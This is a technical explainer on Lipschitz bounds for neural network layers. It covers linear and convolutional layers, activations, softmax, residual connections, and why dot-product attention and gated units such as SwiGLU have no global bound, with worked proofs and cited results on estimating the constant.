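# Lipschitz bounds for neural network components: which operations have them and how to enforce them

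## What a Lipschitz bound says and how bounds combine

A neural network is a chain of functions, each of which takes a list of numbers and returns another. A small change to the input can grow as it passes through the chain, and in many trained image classifiers, a perturbation too small to see can change the predicted class. A Lipschitz bound limits this growth. It is a number K such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. The bound is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who used the condition to settle when a differential equation has exactly one solution (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

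A Lipschitz bound on a classifier's scores gives a robustness certificate, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. Bounds also help keep training stable and make it possible to build invertible networks, which can run backwards from output to input. In differential privacy, where added noise hides the contribution of any one person's data, a bound helps determine how much noise is enough.

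### Definition

A function f has the Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is a norm, that is, a measure of the length of a vector. If K works, so does any larger number. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant of f.

The S-shaped function tanh has Lipschitz constant 1, because its curve is steepest at 0 and has slope 1 there. This is a global bound: it holds for every pair of real numbers. A local bound holds only on a stated region or at a point. The function x² has no global bound, but for x and y between −R and R,

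|x² − y²| = |x + y| · |x − y| ≤ 2R |x − y|,

so 2R is a local bound on that interval. Local bounds are also useful for functions that have a global one, since they can be much smaller. Between 2 and 3 the slope of tanh never exceeds 0.071.

### The Jacobian criterion

For a smooth function of one variable on an interval, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. With many variables, the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, replaces the slope. A small step v from x changes the output by about J(x)v. The operator norm ‖J(x)‖ is the most that J(x) can stretch a vector of length 1. For Euclidean length, this norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of J(x). For a differentiable function on an open convex set, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum (least upper bound) of ‖J(x)‖ over the set. If the supremum is infinite,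 the function has no Lipschitz bound there.

This is because, as the input moves in a straight line from x to y, the output moves at most sup‖J‖ times as fast, so it travels at most sup‖J‖ · ‖x − y‖ in total. No smaller bound holds, because near a point where ‖J(x)‖ is close to the supremum, a tiny step in the most stretched direction changes the output by nearly sup‖J‖ times the length of the step.

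The argument requires the straight line between two inputs to stay inside the set, so *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) restricts the exact formula to convex domains. For example, a function could equal 0 between 0 and 1, equal 1 between 1.001 and 2, and be undefined elsewhere. Its slope is 0 wherever it is defined, but a step of just over 0.001 across the gap changes the output by 1.

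ReLU, the common activation function max(0, x), has no derivative at 0, but the criterion still applies. By Rademacher's theorem (used in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero, and the supremum over the remaining points still gives the constant. The function must already be known to be Lipschitz, because a step function has slope 0 everywhere except at the step and yet has no Lipschitz bound.

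### The constant depends on the norm

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure distance. For example, if a function sums n inputs and every input rises by ε, the output rises by nε. The input moves by √n·ε in the Euclidean norm, so the ratio of output change to input change is √n. In the maximum norm, which records only the largest absolute entry, the input moves by ε and the ratio is n. No other change to the inputs gives a larger ratio in either norm, so these ratios are the function's Lipschitz constants. For a general matrix, the Euclidean constant is the largest singular value, and the maximum-norm constant is the largest sum of absolute values along a row (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*).

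Converting a Lipschitz bound from one norm to another can make it much looser. A Euclidean bound of K on a function of n inputs implies a bound of √n·K in the maximum norm, and √n is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add another choice of norm because their input is a sequence of vectors, one per token. The norm can be the Euclidean length of the whole sequence or the largest Euclidean length of any single token, called the per-token norm. A layer that copies the first token into all N positions has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the per-token norm but √N in the Euclidean norm, because a change to the first token appears N times in the output. A bound can therefore grow with the length of the text in one norm and stay fixed in another, so published bounds for the same layer are comparable only if they use the same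 norm.

### Three ways to have no bound

A function can fail to have a Lipschitz bound in three ways, and the components of neural networks supply cases of each.

- It jumps. The step function, 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, changes by 1 between −ε/2 and ε/2. The ratio of output change to input change is 1/ε, which exceeds any K once ε is small enough. Every Lipschitz function is continuous, so a single jump is fatal. Rounding is an example, and so is any rule that picks the highest score.
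- Its slope is infinite at a point. The square root is continuous, but between 0 and h it rises by √h, a ratio of 1/√h, and this grows without limit as h shrinks.
- Its slope grows without limit as inputs grow. The function x² has slope 2x, which is finite everywhere but has no ceiling. The exponential function fails in the same way.

Restricting the inputs to a bounded region helps only when the problem is a slope that grows without limit as the inputs grow. If the Jacobian is continuous and the region is compact (closed and bounded), then ‖J(x)‖ reaches a finite maximum there. Kim and colleagues mention this as one way to make standard attention Lipschitz. The bound then depends on the region. For x² with |x| ≤ R it is 2R, so doubling R doubles the bound. Shrinking the domain doesn't help with a step function or a square root if the domain still contains 0. The square root has a bound only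 if its inputs stay at least some fixed distance from 0, and for x ≥ a > 0 the constant is 1/(2√a). A step function needs its jump smoothed or its inputs kept on one side of the jump.

### The product rule

Suppose f has the bound K and g has the bound L. Feeding the output of f into g gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ LK ‖x − y‖,

so the product LK is a bound for the composition. The only condition is that the norm on the output of f be the norm on the input of g. Applied along a whole network, the rule turns one bound per layer into a bound for the network. For a chain of weight matrices separated by activations of constant at most 1, it is the product of the spectral norms.

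The sum f + g has the bound K + L, which matters for residual connections. Concatenating the outputs of f and g gives the bound √(K² + L²) in the Euclidean norm. A product may have no global Lipschitz bound even when both factors do. For example, x² has no global bound, although it is the product of x with itself and x has constant 1.

The product rule always gives a valid bound, but the bound is often far too high. For example, suppose two consecutive linear layers have matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). The first layer zeroes the second coordinate and the next layer zeroes the first, so together they send every input to zero. The true constant is 0, but each matrix has spectral norm 1, so the product rule gives 1. The product is tight only when the direction one layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, which seldom happens in real networks. Scaman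 and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which each layer strongly stretches a single random direction. In that case, each activation layer lowers the achievable bound by a factor of about π, so for five linear layers with four activation layers between them, the product is too high by a factor of nearly 100.

Their measurements show how the error grows with depth. They trained small ReLU networks, with 20 neurons per layer, on two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search over the whole input region can find the steepest point fairly reliably. With four layers, the product rule gave a bound of 33, while the search found a maximum slope of 6.6. With ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the maximum slope found was 17.1.

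Activations can also make the bound loose. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, but the rule gives a bound of a million. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but can make the product of norms arbitrarily large. Part of the looseness therefore comes from which weights are used to represent the function. Kuang and colleagues collected reported overestimates ranging from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

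Those figures come from networks trained without regard to the product. The rule is poor at measuring an existing network, but it can still be a good way to build one. If every layer is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves length, the rule gives 1, and the constant of the linear chain is exactly 1. Kuang and colleagues used the product as the training constraint, together with an activation built from cosines and sines. For most of the bounds they tested, they reached a lower classification loss than layers designed around tighter estimates.

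### Computing and estimating the constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. A ReLU neuron has slope 0 or 1, so the Jacobian of a two-layer network is M₂ diag(σ) M₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices and σ is the vector of slopes. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm this matrix takes over all possible σ, and n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ of them. Scaman and Virmaux chose weights that turn this search into maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

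Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a close estimate in the maximum norm or the 1-norm (the sum of absolute entries). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this to every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm, by showing that estimating the Lipschitz constant to within any constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. The reason is similar to the dead neuron example above. If the last ReLU never switches on, the Lipschitz constant is 0, so any estimate correct to within a constant factor would reveal whether it ever does. These worst-case results do not rule out methods that return a valid upper bound on every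 network and a tight one on many.

The main family of such methods uses semidefinite programming. The product rule uses only the fact that the output of a ReLU or tanh neuron never moves further than its input. These methods also use the fact that the output never moves in the opposite direction. If the input changes by Δu and the output by Δv, the two facts together give Δv(Δu − Δv) ≥ 0. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the gain with the function σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. The best Lipschitz bound is μ + λ if the slope of σ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but falls to μ if the slope must lie between 0 and 1.

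Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a method called LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, it gives each neuron i a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for multipliers that make

‖W₁Δv‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δvᵢ(Δuᵢ − Δvᵢ) ≤ 0

for all Δx and Δv, with Δu = W₀Δx. In the actual network the sum is never negative, so the inequality forces ‖W₁Δv‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. The left-hand side is a quadratic form, so the requirement amounts to a certain matrix having no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under a condition of this kind is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum.

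For deeper networks the matrix grows with the total number of neurons, and so do the time and memory needed. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes using one multiplier per neuron, or 4 minutes using one per layer. They did this by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which reintroduces the looseness of the product rule at every split.

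Later work addresses the size of the matrix. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones. Another method, ECLipsE, solves a small program for each layer in turn. According to Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, its memory use does not grow with depth, its running time grows linearly, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. A faster variant replaces each small program with a formula but usually gives looser bounds. Wang et al. (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, extended the semidefinite programming approach to large networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

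How much this tightens the bound varies. On a three-layer network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues got 26.78 from the product rule and 17.88 from ECLipsE, which took nearly five minutes. Searching for the best rescaling of the neurons lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. They also note that semidefinite methods ignore the biases, the constants added at each layer, so their bounds must hold for the worst possible biases. Biases determine whether neurons reach their steepest slopes at the same input, and Kuang and colleagues constructed ReLU networks whose true constant ranges from 0 to the order of the layer's width when only the biases change.

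Local estimates recover some of this information. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) restricts the input to a ball and works out, layer by layer, which slopes each neuron can have. A ReLU whose input stays negative throughout the ball has slope 0 and contributes nothing to the bound. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre.

All these programs need activations whose slopes lie in a known, fixed range. Dot-product attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, and its slopes have no such range over all inputs. For a transformer, the product rule is still the practical way to get a global bound, but it works only if every component has a bound.

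## Linear layers, activation functions, softmax and residual connections

Linear layers, the usual activation functions, max-pooling and softmax all have global Lipschitz bounds. The constant is the norm of the weights for linear layers and a fixed number for the others. Residual connections preserve Lipschitz continuity, but in their standard form they let the bound grow exponentially with depth.

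### Linear layers

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix and b is the bias. The bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the outputs for inputs x and y differ by W(x − y). The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the operator norm of W.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix in Euclidean distance, the largest absolute row sum in the maximum norm, and the largest absolute column sum in the 1-norm. For a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), these constants are 5, 7 and 4. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that computing the row and column sums takes time proportional to the number of weights, while the spectral norm needs an iterative approximation.

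A linear layer in a transformer applies the same matrix W to each token separately, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W for any sequence length. This holds in both the per-token norm and the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence.

Some recent work measures vectors by their root-mean-square (RMS) entry, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. In this norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs is √(d_in/d_out) times its spectral norm. For example, a layer that expands 1,000 features to 4,000 and has a spectral norm of 2 has constant 1 in the RMS norm. For a block whose input and output have the same size, the RMS and Euclidean norms give the same constant.

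### Convolutions

A convolution computes each output value from a small patch of the image, using the same weights at every position. It is also a linear map, so its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is the spectral norm of the matrix that maps the whole image to the whole output. Even for a 32 by 32 pixel image with 64 channels in and out, that matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns.

As a shortcut, some early methods reshaped the kernel (the convolution's weights) into a small matrix with one row per output channel and used that matrix's spectral norm. The matrix describes how one input patch affects the output at one position. But patches overlap in the full convolution, so with a k by k kernel a single pixel can affect k² positions.

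For example, a 3 by 3 kernel that averages nine pixels has every weight equal to 1/9. Reshaped into a single row, it has length √(9 × 1/81) = 1/3. But if the convolution wraps around at the edges, an image of uniform brightness passes through unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is at least 1 and 1/3 is not a valid upper bound.

A factor of three is also the largest possible error for a 3 by 3 kernel. When a k by k kernel moves one pixel at a time, each pixel lies in at most k² patches, so the squared lengths of all patches add up to at most k² times the squared length of the image. The true norm is therefore at most k times the reshaped norm. It is never smaller than the reshaped norm, because the layer can stretch an image that is zero outside one patch by at least that much. In tests on random kernels with a single filter, Gouk and colleagues found that the two norms were very different.

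The exact norm of a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges is the largest magnitude in the kernel's two-dimensional Fourier transform, because these magnitudes are the convolution's singular values. *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses this theorem to compute the norm quickly. The averaging kernel's transform is largest at frequency zero, where it equals the sum of the weights, so the constant is exactly 1. With several channels, the transform gives a small matrix at each frequency, and the constant is the largest singular value of any of these matrices. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) gives the method.

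The Lipschitz constant is simpler in the maximum norm, where Gouk and colleagues show that it is the largest sum of absolute kernel weights for any one output channel.

### Activation functions and pooling

An activation function acts on each number separately, so its Jacobian is diagonal and its Lipschitz constant in every p-norm is its steepest slope. The table gives the values that Luo and colleagues collected, along with the inputs where the slope is steepest.

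| Function | Formula | Lipschitz constant | Steepest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 | every x > 0 |
| tanh | tanh(x) | 1 | x = 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 1/4 | x = 0 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | 1 | approached as x grows |
| SiLU (Swish) | x · sigmoid(x) | about 1.0998 | x ≈ 2.40 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | about 1.1289 | x = √2 |

In the last row, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar to ReLU and are common in transformers. Both have slope 1/2 at zero, so they fall below the line y = x just to the right of zero. They approach that line as x grows, so their slope must exceed 1 somewhere, which is why their Lipschitz constants exceed 1.

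GELU's Lipschitz constant is about 1.1289, the largest absolute value of its slope. The slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Its derivative is φ(x)(2 − x²), so the slope peaks at x = √2, where it is about 1.1289, and is lowest at x = −√2, where it is about −0.129.

GELU's Lipschitz constant is about 1.1289. The excess over 1 is small for one layer but compounds under the product rule, so 24 GELU layers contribute a factor of about 18 to the network's bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) removes the excess by dividing GELU by 1.1289, which makes the activations slightly smaller.

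Loose constants also multiply across layers. Some earlier papers listed the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, which is a valid bound but four times too high. Over ten sigmoid layers, this makes the network's bound about a million times looser.

A constant that describes typical inputs can also be too low to be a global bound. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assigns ReLU a sensitivity of 1/√2, which suits vectors whose positive and negative entries are similar in number and size. ReLU leaves a vector of positive entries unchanged, so 1/√2 doesn't hold for all inputs.

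Not every activation in current use has a global bound: squared ReLU and the gated unit SwiGLU have slopes that grow with their inputs.

Max-pooling replaces each window of an image with its largest value. If no entry of a window changes by more than ε, the maximum can't change by more than ε either, so the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 1. It is also 1 in the Euclidean norm if the windows don't overlap, since each pixel then affects only one output. With overlapping windows it can be higher. For example, if 3×3 windows move two pixels at a time, one pixel can lie in four windows and be the largest value in all of them. Raising it by ε raises four outputs by ε, a Euclidean change of 2ε, so the constant is 2.

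### Softmax

Softmax turns a list of logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Transformers use it to compute attention weights, and classifiers use it to turn scores into class probabilities. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/2.

The proof starts from the Jacobian. Raising zᵢ changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and changes every other pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. In matrix form,

J = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

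where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. This matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its spectral norm is the largest value of vᵀJv over vectors v of length 1. Multiplying out gives

vᵀJv = Σ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σ pᵢvᵢ)².

The right-hand side is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the variance of an entry of v chosen at random, where entry i has probability pᵢ.

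Popoviciu's inequality says that if a random number always lies between a and b, its variance is at most (b − a)²/4. This holds because the variance is no larger than the mean squared distance from the midpoint, and the number is never more than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint. For a vector of length 1, the smallest entry a and the largest entry b satisfy (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2. The variance of the entries is therefore at most 2/4 = 1/2, so 1/2 is a global Lipschitz bound by the Jacobian criterion.

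Softmax has no Lipschitz constant smaller than 1/2. With two equal logits, p = (1/2, 1/2), and the entries of the vector v = (1, −1)/√2 have variance exactly 1/2 under p. With more than two logits, the Jacobian's norm approaches 1/2 as two equal logits grow much larger than the rest, but never reaches it.

Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax's Lipschitz constant is 1/2 in every p-norm. In the maximum norm, the absolute values in row i of the Jacobian add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th softmax output, and this is at most 1/2. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its columns have the same sums, which gives the same bound in the 1-norm. A standard interpolation inequality extends the bound to every p-norm in between. Many earlier papers, including that of Gouk and colleagues, had used 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary, and one had used 1/4, which is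 too small to be a bound.

Nair also measured how close real models come to the limit by adding small random perturbations to the inputs of their softmax functions and recording the largest ratio of output change to input change. On attention scores from prompts in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the largest ratio was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. The ratios for vision transformers and the image classifier ResNet-50 also stayed below 0.5. The worst case therefore nearly occurs on ordinary text, so a bound that covered only realistic scores wouldn't be noticeably better for these language models.

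Softmax is much flatter at many inputs. With two classes, the norm of its Jacobian is 2p₁p₂, which is about 0.02 at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

Many models divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. The division has constant 1/T, so the product rule gives

(1/T) × (1/2) = 1/(2T).

This is the exact constant, because z/T still ranges over all vectors and the Jacobian is 1/T times the one above. At T = 0.1 the constant is 5. In a control task with two actions, Nair measured a constant of 1.9996 at T = 1/4, where the formula gives 2. The constant grows without limit as T approaches zero and softmax approaches argmax, the rule that picks the highest score.

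### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving x + block(x). If the block has Lipschitz bound L, the sum rule gives a bound of 1 + L for the whole connection. This bound can be exact. For example, if the block returns its input unchanged, then L = 1 and the sum is 2x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2.

A standard transformer layer has two sub-layers, attention and a fully connected block, each with its own residual connection. If every block has L = 1, the product rule gives a bound of (1 + L)²⁴ = 2²⁴, or about 17 million, for the 24 residual connections in twelve layers. The true constant may be far lower, since a block can also cancel part of its input, but the bound must cover the case where every block stretches in the same direction as the input. With L = 0.1, the bound falls to 1.1²⁴, or about 10.

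The bound also depends on how the sub-layers are arranged. Let L_A and L_M be the bounds of the attention and fully connected blocks. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) compares the usual serial order, which has the bound (1 + L_A)(1 + L_M), with a parallel layout in which both blocks receive the same input, which has the bound 1 + L_A + L_M. If L_A and L_M are both 1, the parallel bound is 3 per layer instead of 4. It still grows exponentially with depth, but over twelve layers it reaches about 530,000 instead of 17 million.

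A convex combination, meaning a weighted average, stops it. Replace x + block(x) with

(1 − a)x + a · block(x),

where a lies between 0 and 1. The bound becomes (1 − a) + aL, which is 1 when L = 1. Any number of such sub-layers in a row still has the bound 1. Large and colleagues set a = 1/N for a network of N blocks.

When L is above 1, this choice of a also keeps the bound for the whole network, (1 + (L − 1)/N)ᴺ, below e^(L − 1). For L = 2, the bound stays below e, or about 2.7, at any depth, whereas 24 ordinary residual connections would give 3²⁴, or about 280 billion.

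Replacing x + f(x) with (1 − a)x + a·f(x) in each residual block weakens the direct path from input to output. An ordinary residual network passes the input to the last layer unscaled, added to the blocks' outputs. With N = 24 blocks and a = 1/24, the direct path carries only (23/24)²⁴, or about 36%, of the input, and each block adds 1/24 of its output. A larger a gives each block more influence but weakens the direct path further. At a = 1/2, the direct path carries less than a ten-millionth of the input.

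Dividing only the block's output by N, as in x + block(x)/N, avoids this loss. For L = 1, the bound is then (1 + 1/N)ᴺ, which stays below e ≈ 2.72 at any depth.

A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 also cannot increase the distance between two inputs. If two similar inputs need very different scores, the network has to multiply its final outputs by a constant, which raises the bound by the same factor.

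The convex combination keeps the bound at 1 only while every block's bound stays at 1. Large and colleagues initialized their weights to meet this condition but didn't enforce it during training. Their experiments therefore show that such networks train well, but not that the bound still holds after training. Newhouse and colleagues enforced limits on the weights but could not reach high performance without letting the blocks' bounds exceed 1.

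## Why dot-product attention and gated units have no global bound

Dot-product attention, squared ReLU and SwiGLU have no global Lipschitz bound. All three multiply one function of the input by another, so their slopes grow without limit as the inputs grow.

### Dot-product attention

Attention lets each token's output depend on the other tokens in the sequence. An attention head multiplies each token xᵢ by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

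outputᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_h) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d_h).

Here d_h is the number of entries in a query. The weights Pᵢⱼ are the softmax of the scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_h, so they are positive and add up to 1. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix X, the whole head is

softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ/√d_h) XW_V,

where softmax acts on each row separately. A transformer layer runs several heads side by side, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, W_O.

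A dot-product attention head has no global Lipschitz bound, though the reason is not obvious from its parts. The queries, keys and values are linear functions of the input, softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, and an average of the values is never longer than the longest value. If the weights Pᵢⱼ were fixed, the head would be a linear map.

However, the limit on the output's length doesn't limit how fast the output changes. When weight shifts from one value to another, the output moves between them, and they can be any distance apart. The weights can also shift arbitrarily fast, because a small change in a query changes each score in proportion to the length of the key. Scaling up the tokens therefore makes the weights change faster and makes the same change in the weights move the output further. Brau and colleagues explain informally that this happens because the input helps set the weights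 that the layer applies to it.

Attention has a Lipschitz bound when part of its input is held fixed. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) treats self-attention as a special case of cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. If the second sequence is fixed, the output is Lipschitz in the queries, with a bound that depends on the keys and values. In self-attention the two sequences are the same, so the keys and values grow with the input and no single bound covers all inputs.

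### The proof for one-dimensional tokens

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz bound in any p-norm, as long as the weight matrices aren't zero. The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. If we leave out the value weight, the output for token i is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, where the attention weights Pᵢⱼ are the softmax of the scores a·xᵢ·xⱼ and a is the product of the query and key weights.

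Suppose xᵢ = 0. Every score in row i is then 0, so every weight is 1/N and the output is the mean m of the N tokens. Now raise xᵢ to a small number h. To first order in h, the weight on token j becomes

(1/N)(1 + ah(xⱼ − m)).

If a is positive, tokens above the mean gain weight and tokens below it lose weight. This shifts the output by

ah · (1/N) Σⱼ (xⱼ − m)xⱼ = ah · Var,

where Var is the variance of the N tokens. Token i has also risen by h itself, and its weight is 1/N, which adds h/N. The Jacobian entry for the effect of token i on its own output is therefore

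a · Var + 1/N.

The variance can be as large as we like, so the Jacobian has no upper limit and attention has no global Lipschitz bound.

For example, if a = 1 and the tokens are 0, −s and s, their mean is 0 and their variance is 2s²/3, so the entry for the first token is (2s² + 1)/3. This is 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100.

The same effect occurs with a finite step. At s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its scores with the three tokens to 0.0001, −1 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The output moves from 0 to about 57.5, about 5,750 times the change in the input. At s = 1,000, a step of 0.001 moves the output by about 575.

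The proof for tokens with many entries is the same, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance. Language models usually add a causal mask, which gives later tokens zero weight. Masked attention still has no global bound, because the last token's output depends on the whole sequence.

Kim and colleagues also checked the result numerically. When they searched for inputs that maximise the norm of the Jacobian, the norm diverged. In another test, they tried to recover the input x of a residual connection from its output x + c·f(x), where f was an attention layer with random weights and c was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A simple iteration is guaranteed to recover x if c·f has a Lipschitz bound below 1, but it failed when they set one token to zero and chose the others at random, as in the proof.

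### Biases and finite inputs

The proof uses a token at zero, where the query is zero and all the weights are equal. Adding a bias to the queries only moves the problem to a different token. If the query is xᵢ + 5, for instance, it is zero at xᵢ = −5, and the slope there still grows with the variance of the tokens. Kim and colleagues show that the same holds in higher dimensions whenever W_Q has full rank. A bias on the keys has no effect because it adds the same amount to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax output.

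A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length, so some Lipschitz bound does hold over its possible inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that having to restrict the inputs is not a significant limitation in practice, because a transformer's input space is finite and therefore bounded. But the bound may be too large to be useful. In the example above, the slope is already 6,667 with no token further than 100 from zero.

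### Squared ReLU and gated units

The feed-forward blocks of a transformer process each token separately, but many of them also multiply functions of the input. The simplest case is squared ReLU, max(0, x)², which has slope 2x for positive x. *Training nGPT* (2026) uses it in a transformer built around normalised vectors, following the Nemotron-3 architecture, and compares it with SwiGLU. SwiGLU had up to 1% lower training loss but ran up to 5% slower.

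SwiGLU is the most widely used gated unit in current language models, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, according to *Prox* (2026). It computes

W_o[SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_v x],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of W_g x are the gates, and those of W_v x are the values they multiply. Each factor has a Lipschitz bound, but the product doesn't. If a gate and its value both equal t, their product is t·SiLU(t) = t²·sigmoid(t). For large positive t this is close to t², so its slope is about 2t.

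A gated unit can lack a global Lipschitz bound even when its output doesn't grow quadratically. An older design multiplies a value v by sigmoid(g), where g is the gate. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so the output never exceeds v in magnitude. But its slope is 1/4 at g = 0, so a small change h in the gate there changes the output by about vh/4, and v can be arbitrarily large.

For the gated unit v·sigmoid(g) to have no global Lipschitz bound, the gate g and the value v must use different weights, so that v can be large while g stays near 0. If g and v are always equal, the unit is v·sigmoid(v), or SiLU, which has a global bound of about 1.1.

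SwiGLU's quadratic growth also causes trouble in training. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, link it to extreme activations, which can exceed the range of 8-bit and 4-bit number formats and destabilise training. They compare two remedies:

- SwiGLU-Clip cuts off the gate and the value at fixed limits. This gives a global Lipschitz bound, because both factors are then bounded and each has a Lipschitz bound of its own.
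- PowLU replaces SiLU(g), for positive g, with g^(m/(√g + 1))·sigmoid(g), where m = 3 in their experiments. This factor never exceeds about 5.3 and approaches 1 as g grows, so the output grows only linearly. But PowLU still has no global bound, for the same reason as the sigmoid gate: v multiplies the slope of the gate factor.

In the 8-bit training runs, clipping delayed the sudden jumps in training loss but did not prevent them, while training with PowLU was more stable. So in this comparison, a global bound was neither sufficient nor necessary for stable training.

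### Bounds for gated units with normalised inputs

Most current language models normalise each token before the feed-forward block, which limits its length. Pethick used this to derive a Lipschitz bound for SwiGLU. Let z be the normalised token. The Jacobian of the SwiGLU block at z is

W_o[diag(SiLU′(W_g z) ⊙ W_v z) W_g + diag(SiLU(W_g z)) W_v],

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. The first term comes from changes in the gates and the second from changes in the values.

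The bound involves two norms of W_g and W_v because each matrix appears both inside and outside a diagonal matrix. The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry. Each entry of W_v z is the dot product of z with one row of W_v, so its absolute value is at most the length of that row times ‖z‖. The row norm of W_v, the length of its longest row, therefore limits the spectral norm of the diagonal matrix. Outside the diagonal matrices, W_g and W_v multiply the change in z, which can point in any direction, so their spectral norms apply.

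Write r for a row norm and s for a spectral norm, with subscripts for the matrices. The slope of SiLU is at most L ≈ 1.1, and |SiLU(t)| ≤ |t|, so the norm of the Jacobian is at most

‖z‖ · s_o(L·r_v·s_g + r_g·s_v).

Including the normalisation layer gives Pethick's bound for the whole block:

√d · ω · s_o(L·r_v·s_g + r_g·s_v),

where d is the number of entries in a token and ω depends on the normalisation layer. Pethick's version of RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, keeps the root-mean-square entry below a chosen limit τ and never increases the distance between two tokens. For this layer ω = τ/2. Simply multiplying the maximum length of z, √d·τ, by the layer's maximum slope, 1, would give a bound twice as large. But z is close to its maximum length only when the original token is long, and there the normalisation layer has a small slope.

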